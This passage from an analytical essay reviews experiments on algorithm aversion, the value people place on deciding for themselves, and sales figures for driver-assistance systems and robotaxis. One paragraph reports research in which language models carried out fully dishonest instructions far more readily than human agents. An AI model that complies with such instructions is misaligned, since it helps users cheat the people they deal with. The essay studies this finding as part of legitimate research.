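*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same school-test task to compare adjustment with full delegation. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between forecasts from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. For 108 of them, the chosen forecast automatically became their answer, while the other 184 could change it as much as they liked.

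People chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they had to delegate fully, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust its forecasts. The option to adjust also raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People with this option changed 63 per cent of the forecasts, but they were less likely to change a badly wrong forecast (60 per cent) than one with a smaller error (64 per cent), and they changed the badly wrong ones by less. They were still more confident in their answers than the people who had delegated.

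An increase of 0.6 percentiles hardly matters in itself. The failure to find the worst forecasts is more troubling because catching large errors is the usual reason for having a supervisor, and later research on human monitoring raises the same concern in more realistic settings. But these supervisors saw the same facts as the algorithm and received no feedback, so they had little way to tell which forecasts were bad. A doctor who can examine the patient has information that an algorithm reading the file may lack, so her corrections could well improve the result.

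The two sets of experiments compare adjustment with different alternatives, which could explain why they seem to disagree about whether it helps. In the 2016 paper, many people who could not adjust the model ignored it and did worse on their own. In Zurich, people who could not adjust the forecast had to accept it, and it was usually better than their corrected version. The first round of the 2016 paper's third study fits this explanation, since people who adjusted freely did worse than those who had to accept the model's numbers. User control therefore improves results when it persuades people to use a better system that they would otherwise refuse. If they would use the system anyway, the case for control depends on the errors they catch.

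### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found that people prefer algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), gave participants advice and measured how far they moved towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a person weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163" and settles on 153, she has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and 100 per cent means she adopted it completely.

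In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds. The researchers told some of them that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those participants' guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 45 per cent when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30 per cent when they thought people had. The researchers found the same preference when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37 against 21 per cent) and how attractive a stranger would find a possible date (38 against 26 per cent). They also asked 119 academics to predict the dating result, and the academics on average expected the opposite.

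Experience in a field weakened the preference for algorithmic advice. When 70 US national security professionals answered similar questions, some of them about world politics, they gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. Doctors, lawyers and engineers may similarly resist AI products that beginners accept.

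Even ordinary participants usually gave more weight to their own first guess than to the algorithm. In a further experiment, participants gave a weight of only 34 per cent to an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates, although adopting its answers completely would have been more accurate.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no record of the algorithm's performance. They point out that in the 2015 experiments, too, people without such a record preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. The people who showed aversion had seen the model make mistakes.

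Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task with 403 people who had no track record to go on. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88 per cent bet on the algorithm, but only 66 per cent did so when the alternative was their own. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgement.

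Lastly, evidence that people welcome algorithmic advice does not show that they would let an algorithm act alone. Taking advice is close to using assistive AI, while being replaced by an algorithm is closer to using an autonomous agent. A woman who gives an algorithm's advice 45 per cent of the weight counts as appreciative if she would give a person's advice 30 per cent. But if she must choose between the algorithm and her own judgement for the whole task, she may choose her own judgement because she already trusts it more, and the same attitude would then count as aversion.

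### The type of task and the newest evidence

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the task. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) cites Castelo and colleagues (2019) on this variation, and lists finding a romantic partner, naming a child and choosing a summer camp among the tasks that may seem unsuitable for an algorithm. It also cites a 2023 paper by Castelo, which states that people prefer humans most strongly when a task bears on a person's identity and has no clear standard for a good answer. The dating experiment by Logg and colleagues may not be a real exception, because its participants were predicting a stranger's taste rather than choosing a date for themselves.

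Qin and colleagues tested a similar idea in a meta-analysis that, according to MIT Sloan, pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task called for a personal approach. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports that people preferred AI only when they considered it more capable than humans and the task was not personal, as in fraud detection. Better AI would meet the first condition but not the second.

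Two other meta-analyses found a slight average preference for humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, pooled two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI would fall at about the 42nd percentile of responses to humans, with 50 meaning no difference. The paper describes this resistance as fast-changing and often an artefact of how researchers study it. In Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, Valenzuela says that responses are most negative in high-stakes fields such as transport and law, and least negative in business operations. *From Tools to Agents* (2025), by Li, Lai and Wang, analysed 136 studies of over 119,000 people and also found a small, decreasing reluctance. Its measure combines favourable attitudes with decisions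 to use AI, so it cannot show whether stated and revealed preferences agree.

Results from recent individual experiments are mixed. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (2026), tried to reproduce algorithm aversion in two large preregistered studies and found appreciation instead. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separated doubts about an algorithm's ability from a dislike of choosing one, and found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions. By contrast, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports that people judged AI advice more slowly and cautiously than human advice and, in one of its two experiments, agreed with it less on difficult cases.

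People may still prefer human advice to advice from generative AI, which includes language models. American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate such advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect". Aversion to AI may not have disappeared, but the larger analyses give little reason to expect a strong and lasting dislike of AI in general. They also mostly compare AI with humans, and a buyer who prefers an AI adviser to a human one may still want to make the final decision herself.

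### Proposed causes

Whether algorithm aversion would create demand for assistive AI depends on its cause. Sunstein and Gaffe list a dozen possible causes, and the table gives the six most relevant here. The last column is an inference about what each cause would lead a buyer to want.

| Proposed cause | Example | What the buyer would want |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for agency and control | Planning one's own holiday | To decide personally, even if the result is worse |
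| Moral or emotional qualms | Decisions on bail or asylum | A human decision-maker, not necessarily herself |
| Belief in one's unique skills | A cardiologist with 20 years' experience | To rely on her own judgement |
| Less forgiveness for machine errors | Giving up on an algorithm after bad advice | An AI with fewer or less visible errors |
| Lack of understanding and trust | Social media algorithms | Explanations, or time to get used to it |
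| Task seems unsuitable | Naming a child | A human choice for that task |

Only the wish for agency gives people a reason to stay in charge even when they know an algorithm would do better. The cardiologist's belief may last nearly as long, because accepting that a machine is better would devalue her expertise. Sunstein and Gaffe expect this kind of aversion to be especially hard to overcome. Aversion based on errors or unfamiliarity should weaken as AI improves and spreads, or as its mistakes become harder to see.

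Even the wish for agency is hard to identify. Someone who insists on choosing her own investments may enjoy choosing, want responsibility for the outcome or hope to learn from her mistakes. Sunstein and Gaffe also describe people who find decisions stressful and would gladly hand them over. Isolating the value people place on deciding itself requires experiments in which participants know what each option is worth, and forecasting tasks do not give them that information.

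### What forecasting tasks leave out

An AI agent may work for hours and take hundreds of actions, but a forecast is a single number that a person can check and change in seconds. The term for supervision time in the decision rule, c·t, is therefore close to zero in these experiments. In the 2015 experiments and the first two studies of the 2016 paper, people who bet on the model still had to enter their own forecasts, so delegating saved them no work. The experiments removed the main reason for using an agent, so they probably understate how many people would delegate when it saves them time.

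Adjustment also works differently with agents. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles has no obvious equivalent when an agent is rewriting a program. By the time the user steps in, a mistake in an early step may already have affected everything after it. The experiments do not show whether people who are content with making small changes to a forecast would also be content with approving a plan they have not studied.

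However, buyers may be more cautious with agents than these experiments suggest, at least at first, because the stakes are higher. A bad forecast cost participants part of a bonus, while an agent can send a damaging email or delete a customer's records. Li and colleagues also cite research in which people who saw AI as an agent rather than a tool were more averse to being betrayed by it and held it to higher standards of trust.

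That caution may fade where failures go unnoticed. Participants in the 2015 experiments learned the right answer after every practice forecast, and Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* points out that most of the evidence comes from one-off decisions. In the first of its five studies, experienced participants tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. For example, an agent might save its user $10 on each of 99 jobs and then cost her $2,000 on the hundredth. She would end up about $1,000 worse off, but the first 99 jobs would give her reason to stop checking its work.

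## Experiments on the value of deciding for oneself

Economists measure the control premium, the k in the decision rule, by finding out what a person thinks each option is worth and then seeing how much she gives up to decide for herself. In most of these experiments the delegate is another person, so comparing them with experiments on AI helps show whether people who turn down an AI object to machines in particular or would turn down any delegate.

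### Putting a price on a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a game between a boss and a subordinate, much like the one in Aghion and Tirole's model. Whoever holds the right to decide picks a project and chooses how much effort to put into it. One project is better for the boss and another for the subordinate. More effort costs more but makes success likelier. The measurement has three steps:

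1. The boss chooses the project and the effort that will apply if she keeps control. She also names the least effort she would accept from the subordinate in return for handing over. If he chooses at least that much effort, he takes over.
2. Her answers define two gambles: the one she faces if she keeps control, and the one she faces if she hands over to a subordinate who only just meets her minimum. By naming that minimum, she has in effect declared the two equally good.
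3. Later, she puts a price on each gamble separately, with no decision right attached to either.

If the right to decide had no value of its own, participants would price the gamble from keeping control and the gamble from handing it over equally. Suppose a participant prices the first at $12 and the second at $14 (invented numbers). She refused to give up a $12 gamble for anything worth less than $14, so deciding is worth $2 to her. In the experiment, the gamble from handing over control was worth about 17 per cent more on average than the gamble from keeping it, and a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its effect on their earnings.

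The boss's choice also affected what the subordinate earned, so part of the 17 per cent may reflect a liking for power over another person, which would not carry over to software. Companies may also differ from individuals. In later experiments, teams that agreed easily valued decision rights much less than individuals did, often at close to nothing, while teams that argued valued them very highly.

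Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz in which nobody had power over anybody else. An earlier version of the paper (2012) describes the procedure. Each participant saw ten logic questions from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each one. She then made ten choices between two bets, with her estimates shown on the screen. One bet paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid the same if her partner answered a different question correctly. She took the quiz after making these choices.

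Both bets paid the same amount, so a dislike of risk could not explain her choice. Overconfidence could not explain it either, because the researchers compared her choices with her own estimates of each person's chances. If she bet on herself after giving herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 55 per cent, she knowingly gave up an expected $1.

Based on their own probability estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets for control. In the 2012 version, this came to $0.62 to $1.19 per bet, and overconfidence explained about two-thirds of the extra betting on oneself, with the control premium explaining the rest. The most common premium was zero, and some people preferred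 to bet on their partner. The researchers suspect that they underestimated the premium, because seeing the two probabilities side by side made the cost of control obvious. People in a separate group that never estimated probabilities bet on themselves more often, although overconfidence could have contributed.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp removed skill from the decision in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). They had 1,422 people choose online between pairs of lotteries, and adjusted one prize until each person considered two lotteries equally good. Each person then decided, at various prices, whether to choose between those two lotteries personally or let a stranger choose. They had nothing to gain from choosing well, because they liked both lotteries equally.

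On average, people would pay 5.0 per cent of the lottery's expected value to make the choice. The average hides a wide spread:

- 54 per cent would pay to choose, and on average they would pay 14 per cent of the lottery's value.
- 19 per cent would pay nothing either way.
- 27 per cent would pay to have the stranger choose, on average 9 per cent of the value.

Freundt and colleagues think their premium is smaller than the two earlier ones because their design removes more of the other reasons for keeping control. They also gave some participants standard questionnaires about control and freedom, including one on how much control a person wants, but the answers were almost unrelated to how much people would pay for control. Surveys that find a strong wish for control may therefore be a poor guide to who would pay for it.

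### Machines or any delegate

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same participants decided separately how much to delegate to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers conclude that much of what looks like algorithm aversion may be a general wish to decide for oneself.

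This is consistent with the airline experiment by Logg and colleagues. It matters for the hopeful argument because people could still want to decide for themselves even if they no longer distrusted machines.

However, that wish may be weaker when the delegate is a machine. Freundt and colleagues repeated their experiment with 195 people who could leave the choice to a coin toss. The average premium fell from 67 points to 33, or from 5.0 to about 2.4 per cent of the lottery's value. Among those who had chosen most consistently between the lotteries, it was too small to distinguish from zero. People apparently pay partly to stop another person from deciding for them. A coin has no judgement or goals, so the premium might be larger for an AI that seems more like a person.

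People's willingness to delegate may also depend on what the algorithm is designed to do. According to TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of work by a Swiss economics institute, most people were willing from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it simply maximised expected winnings. Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm that estimated their preferences from their earlier choices. Dissatisfaction with what the algorithms chose did not explain the difference. An AI agent that books holidays or answers email has to infer what its user wants, so it is more like the less popular algorithm.

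### Control against better results

Buyers rarely pay money for control. More often they accept a worse or slower result in exchange for it. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) examined this choice in three experiments. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, although the samples described for the individual experiments add up to 631. Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each either left the final decision to the participant or acted automatically, and each offered either a better or a worse result.

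In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their income at an expected return of 3 or 21 per cent. The second used the same returns but gave each person a real £1 to invest. The third concerned an imagined dating service that found suitable matches with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each factor explained. The first figure in each cell is for what the algorithm offered, and the second is for what the human offered.

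| Experiment | Better results | Having the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 25.5% and 20.1% | 1.4% and 2.0% |
| Investing, real £1 | 24.8% and 21.4% | 0.5% and under 0.1% (neither distinguishable from zero) |
| Dating, imagined | 10.1% and 7.5% | 14.8% and 13.3% |

When investing, people cared far more about returns than about control, and the effect of control was no longer detectable when real money was at stake. In dating, control mattered more than accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence on personal tasks. However, participants in the dating experiment didn't have to go on the date, and the result would be less striking if real consequences also weakened the wish for control in dating.

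These percentages also depend on the options the researchers offered. Few people would accept a return of 3 per cent instead of 21 per cent to keep the final say. If the choice had been between 9 and 10 per cent, control would probably have explained a larger share. The investing experiments show that a large improvement in results can outweigh control, but not how people choose between products that perform almost equally well.

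People seem more reluctant to give up control in strategic games. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers with AI delegates in negotiations among several parties. Users preferred the adviser, although it took more mental effort and the delegate offered economic gains. Those who preferred the adviser valued being "in control", while those who preferred the delegate liked having less to think about. The paper calls this a control premium, but the explanation is post hoc and the paper describes its findings as suggestive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a similar pattern in a game where a group must avoid a shared loss. Groups succeeded more often when members delegated to artificial agents, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. The review suggests that very unequal earnings may have put them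 off. If so, they were objecting to the results as much as to the loss of control.

### Robots and agents with adjustable autonomy

Robots let researchers vary autonomy directly. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The arm's movement blended the person's command with the robot's own:

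movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The parameter α sets how much the robot steers. At 0 the person steers alone, and at 1 the robot chooses the direction, although it moves only while the person pushes the joystick. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths to the object, but people felt less in control of it. Their sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens, tended to be stronger when the paths were longer (a correlation of 0.52).

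Participants then set α themselves with a dial. In about 54 per cent of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5, where the dial started. It was near 1 in about 20 per cent and at 0 in 5 per cent. In two-thirds of the trials, nobody touched the dial once the task had begun. The settings near 0.5 could mean that people like sharing control equally, or that they didn't bother to change the default. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point may have influenced the settings. They also told participants that speed did not matter, which removed one of the main reasons to want more help.

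In an earlier experiment, people with spinal cord injuries, who might really use a robotic arm, used one over three weeks with either manual control or full autonomy. Full autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. For people who depend on others for many everyday tasks, moving the arm themselves may be much of the benefit, so this result may not apply to an office worker processing invoices.

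People can feel in control of a robot that acts alone if they have told it what to do. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate household robots at four levels of autonomy. Participants felt less agency when the robot acted autonomously or when a third party programmed or operated it. But they largely kept their sense of agency when the user had programmed the robot, even if it then acted autonomously. For riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants more strongly preferred robots that prioritized their control. Participants only rated and ranked the robots, so they didn't have to pay for the extra control or spend time supervising a robot.

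An AI agent can also return control only at certain moments. In an experiment with 450 people, researchers combined three levels of autonomy in a language-model agent with three levels of personalisation. Personalisation generally raised people's privacy concerns and lowered their trust. Both effects were weaker when the agent handed back control after detecting a possible privacy leak, because people felt more in control. Such an agent is commercially attractive because it would take up little of the user's time. Its safety weakness is that it decides when to ask. If it fails to notice a leak, the user may still feel in control but gets no chance to stop it.

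### People who would rather not decide

For the 27 per cent who would pay a stranger to choose, k is negative, so they would hand over a task even if supervising it took no time or effort. Freundt and colleagues cannot tell whether these people dislike choosing or enjoy leaving things to chance. People may also delegate to avoid blame, though this is less likely in Freundt and colleagues' experiment because the choice affected nobody else. Owens and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people used an intermediary to shift the blame for a harmful decision.

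Delegating to AI can make dishonesty easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and most were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. But fewer than one in five were honest when they only had to set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from a lie without stating it. In other experiments, where people gave instructions in ordinary language, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest ones.

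Cheating also increased among people who had no choice about delegating. The experiments therefore show that vague delegation makes cheating easier, but they don't show how many buyers would seek out an agent for that reason. Those who did would have a motive to avoid detailed logs and approval steps, since either could reveal what they knew. Their demand would push developers away from systems that are easy to oversee, and the harm would fall on the people they cheated.

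### The premium beside the time an agent saves

None of these experiments measured the monetary value people place on supervising an AI agent. The closest recent work, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 289 US adults about handing everyday and work tasks to agents. Many respondents wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say. The researchers also asked how much people would pay to automate each task, but the answers measure the value of the agent, not the value of having a say over what it does.

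A rough comparison is still possible using the programmer's job, which used to take four hours and now takes an agent five minutes to finish and her 30 minutes to check. If the finished job is worth four hours of her time, or $160 at $40 an hour, each premium equals a number of minutes she would spend to stay in charge.

| Experiment | Average premium | In dollars on this job | Time it would pay for |
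|---|---|---|---|
| Freundt and colleagues, coin toss | 2.4% | $4 | 6 minutes |
| Freundt and colleagues, human delegate | 5% | $8 | 12 minutes |
| Owens and colleagues | 8–15% | $13–24 | 19–36 minutes |
| Bartling and colleagues | about 17% | $27 | 40 minutes |

Doing the whole job herself would take almost four hours longer than letting the agent do it, and none of these premiums comes close to covering that time. The larger ones could cover a 30-minute check. With a 5 per cent premium, she would skip the check unless she also expected it to prevent costly failures. By these figures, a wish for control might support demand for brief reviews and stop buttons, but it would rarely persuade anyone to give up a capable agent.

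Even this may be too generous, because the sums in the experiments were tiny. The average premium in the online lottery experiment was less than 7 pence. Freundt and colleagues found a similar premium, measured in points, when they repeated the experiment with students at higher stakes, so percentages may be a fair guide over a small range, but nobody has shown that they hold for a job worth $160. If the premium is instead a fixed sum of about a dollar, as in the quiz, it pays for only one or two minutes of the programmer's time, which is enough to click an approval button but not to read the code.

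The participants also made only about ten paid choices each, whereas an agent's user may face that many requests in a morning. At 12 minutes each, ten jobs would take two hours. People's wish to decide may weaken when they have to give up time for it so often, and a company paying for those two hours may not let its staff spend them that way.

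## What drivers say they want and what they buy

In the laboratory, people rarely gave up more than a dollar to stay in control, while car buyers spend thousands of dollars and live with the choice for years. Researchers have also been asking drivers about automation for about a decade, so what drivers say can be compared with what they buy.

### What drivers say

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has found that drivers want automation that keeps them involved. *Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) is based on the institute's survey of 1,010 US drivers. Eighty per cent wanted to use lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Some versions allow hands-free driving under certain conditions, while others require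 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. More drivers preferred the hands-on version, according to IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022). Drivers also overwhelmingly wanted to trigger each automated lane change themselves.

A carmaker that offered only one version of lane centring would lose fewer customers with the hands-on design. Among drivers who wanted lane centring, about two-thirds of those who preferred it hands-on or didn't mind said they would buy a car with the hands-on version, but fewer than half would buy one with the hands-free version. Over three-quarters of those who preferred hands-free driving would buy either.

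Most drivers also said they would be comfortable with a car that monitored them, whether through sensors in the steering wheel or a camera tracking their hands or eyes. This supports the hopeful argument, because buyers say they would accept a feature that makes supervision more reliable. However, some drivers who preferred hands-free driving said they liked it because it would let them do other things on the road.

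The survey is limited evidence that drivers want control, for two reasons. When the researchers asked about buying automated lane changing, they told people to assume that price was not an issue. Also, both versions of lane centring are partial automation, so the driver still has to watch the road. The answers therefore show how involved people want to be at one level of autonomy, but not whether they would like a car that drives itself.

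Surveys have found little enthusiasm for self-driving cars. Fortune (2017) reported a survey by AAA, the US motoring association, in which 78 per cent of people were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, yet 59 per cent wanted autonomous technology in their next car. These answers are consistent if people want help with driving but still want to drive. In 2025, only 13 per cent told AAA that they would trust a self-driving car, and 53 per cent said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi (a taxi with no human driver). The share who would trust a self-driving car had been 15 per cent in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2024. Kelley Blue Book gives the sample as 888 people and the margin of error as 4.4 percentage points, so these changes may be sampling error.

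AAA's research foundation has tracked opinions for longer. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that people moved towards preferring partial automation, whatever they had chosen at first. They became more comfortable with fully automated trains and less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. A wish to stay in control cannot easily explain this difference, since passengers don't control trains or taxis either. At every level of automation, the most common worry was a malfunction. In the decision rule, this corresponds to p_a, the chance that the system fails when it works alone, and that worry should fade if the technology proves reliable.

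In *Are consumers willing to pay to let cars drive for them?* (2017), Daziano, Sarrias and Leard asked 1,260 Americans to choose between hypothetical cars that differed in price, automation and other features. The average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation. The extra $1,400 looks small for a car that would free its owner from driving. Someone who drives for 300 hours a year and values that time at $10 an hour would save $3,000 worth of time in the first year. Respondents may have doubted that full automation would work, or they may have disliked giving up control. These averages combine three groups of similar size, with high, modest and no demand for automation. A significant share of people would pay over $10,000 for full automation.

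Survey results also conflict. *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (Mixon, 2026) cites a 2025 study by the research firm AutoPacific in which 43 per cent of people planning to buy a new car named hands-free motorway driving as the feature they wanted most. Mixon markets Ford's hands-free system, so he had reason to pick a favourable number. But both results could be accurate, because a feature can be the first choice of a large minority and still put off many other buyers.

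### What Tesla's figures measure

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is only partial automation despite its name. For the third quarter of 2026, Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67 per cent more than a year earlier. It also said that over 75 per cent of its new cars in North America came with FSD, up from 55 per cent the previous quarter. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that the software costs $99 a month, and that consumers as a whole largely reject car subscriptions.

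Three-quarters may overstate the share of these buyers who want a car that drives itself. Tesla used to include Autopilot, a simpler system that could keep the car in its lane. The Next Web's *Tesla’s self-driving software is selling faster than ever* reports that Tesla has discontinued it, so new cars come only with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, unless the buyer adds FSD. A driver who wants only the hands-on lane centring that was popular in the IIHS survey therefore has to pay for FSD, and Tesla counts her as a subscriber.

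The end of Autopilot probably explains little of the jump from 55 to 75 per cent, though, because Tesla had already withdrawn it when the company reported the lower figure. Buyers may have liked the newer software. Some may also be paying now because they expect unsupervised driving later, which Tesla says customers' cars will be capable of by the summer of 2027, in approved areas and with the newest hardware. Those buyers do want autonomy, but Tesla's figures don't show how many there are.

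The total of 1.74 million also includes people who did not recently choose to pay. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) counts owners who bought the software outright as active subscribers, even if they paid years ago. Outright purchase was available until February 2026 and cost as much as $15,000 at one time, then later $8,000. When Tesla first published the number, in its earnings report for the last quarter of 2025, outright purchases made up 70 per cent of it, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time*. By the third quarter of 2026 they made up about half. The number of people paying monthly therefore rose from roughly 330,000 to 870,000 in nine months, so most of the recent growth came from new decisions to pay.

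Tesla has not published how many subscribers cancel, so it is unclear how long those people will keep paying. Every new Tesla comes with a free month of FSD, but Tesla leaves free trials out of its count. The company also has a strong reason to maximise the count, because chief executive Elon Musk's pay package includes a target of 10 million active subscriptions.

Comparing subscriptions with all the cars Tesla has ever delivered makes FSD look much less popular. The table uses Tesla's figures, and its last total adds the 486,532 cars that Tesla (2026) delivered in the third quarter.

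| Quarter | Active FSD subscriptions | Teslas delivered to date | Subscriptions per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 million | 8.5 million | 12 |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 million | 8.9 million | 12 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 million | 9.2 million | 14 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 million | 9.7 million | 15 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 million | about 10.2 million | 17 |

This ratio understates demand because many of those 10.2 million cars cannot use FSD. Some are no longer on the road, and others are in countries that have not approved the system, which was available in only 12 countries in July 2026. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports for the Chinese company Tencent that by October, nine European Union countries had approved FSD and it had over 100,000 users there. Germany was not among the nine, so the ratio counts every German owner as having turned FSD down.

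Older cars also run weaker software. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla began giving US owners of cars with its previous computer a reduced version of the current software. On its October earnings call, Tesla skipped a leading shareholder question about upgrading those cars, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). A fair measure would count only cars with current hardware in approved countries. Tesla doesn't publish that figure, but it is probably well above 17 per cent and below 75 per cent.

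### Renewals at GM and Ford

General Motors (GM) provides better evidence because its customers use Super Cruise for years before deciding whether to pay for it separately. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, though they must keep watching the road. Many cars include three years of service in the price. After that, it costs around $40 a month or $400 a year, according to InsideEVs' *GM’s Next-Gen Super Cruise Is Training On ‘100 Years Of Human Driving’*.

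Like Tesla, GM reports large subscription numbers, but its totals include people whose subscription came with the car. EMobility+'s *GM Delivers Strong 2025 Performance, Boosts Shareholder Returns and Sets Confident Outlook* (2026) reports over 620,000 Super Cruise subscriptions at the end of 2025, nearly 80 per cent more than a year earlier, and GM (2026) expects more than 850,000 by the end of 2026. Subscription Insider's *GM and Tesla Report Growing Demand for Connected-Car Subscription* (2026) notes that GM has not said how many customers pay separately. Only 30 to 40 per cent keep paying after their three years run out. A separate Subscription Insider article warns that including a service in another purchase can make demand look stronger than it is.

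GM also says that more than half of Super Cruise drivers use the system every week, and nearly 85 per cent at least once a month, but its other figures suggest that they don't use it for long. In the year to April 2026, customers drove with Super Cruise for 7.1 million hours over 28.7 million trips. The number of equipped cars grew by about 70 per cent in that year, to nearly 750,000, so the average was probably around 600,000. That is about one trip a week and 12 hours a year for each car. At $400 a year, an average user would pay about $33 for each hour of hands-free driving, and would still have to watch the road.

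The decision rule helps explain why so many people stop paying. Unlike an AI agent, partial automation saves the driver almost no time, because she has to supervise it for the whole trip, so she is paying for comfort. Someone who lets Super Cruise lapse may think resting her arms isn't worth $400, even if she has no special wish to steer. Weak demand for partial automation is therefore poor evidence that people would refuse a car that freed up their time.

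Ford charges $49.99 a month, $495 a year or a one-off $2,495 for its hands-free system, BlueCruise, but hasn't published comparable renewal rates. Mixon says US customers drove 88 per cent more hands-free miles with it in 2025 than in 2024. Much of the increase probably came from growth in the number of equipped cars, which rose by over half a million in 2025 to 1.22 million worldwide, or by around 70 per cent. BlueCruise trips rose by only 50 per cent, which suggests that drivers used it for longer trips rather than more often.

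### Eyes-off driving

Conditional automation (SAE Level 3) lets the driver look away and do other things until the car signals her to take over. Mercedes-Benz was the first company to sell such a system in the United States. Its Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain motorways, at up to 40 miles per hour. In January 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the reasons were weak demand and high production costs.

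This failure is weak evidence about whether drivers want to look away, because motorway traffic outside a jam usually moves faster than 40 miles per hour, so a typical owner could use Drive Pilot for only a small part of her driving. Other companies still expect demand for eyes-off driving. GM plans to launch it in the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and Tesla's promised unsupervised FSD would go further. No carmaker has yet sold ordinary drivers a system that lets them look away on most trips, so there is no sales record to compare with the surveys.

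### Robotaxis

Robotaxi passengers have less control than the owner of any of these cars, because they choose a destination and take no part in the driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. It passed 250,000 in April 2025 and reached 500,000 in March 2026, according to Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In the same years, more than half of Americans told AAA they wouldn't choose to ride in a robotaxi.

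Some of this growth came from reaching new customers. Waymo operated commercially in three cities at the start of 2025 and in ten by March 2026. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14, after tens of thousands of people had signed up for access (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). While people are waiting for a service, the number of cars on the road limits the number of rides, so ride counts show only the minimum demand.

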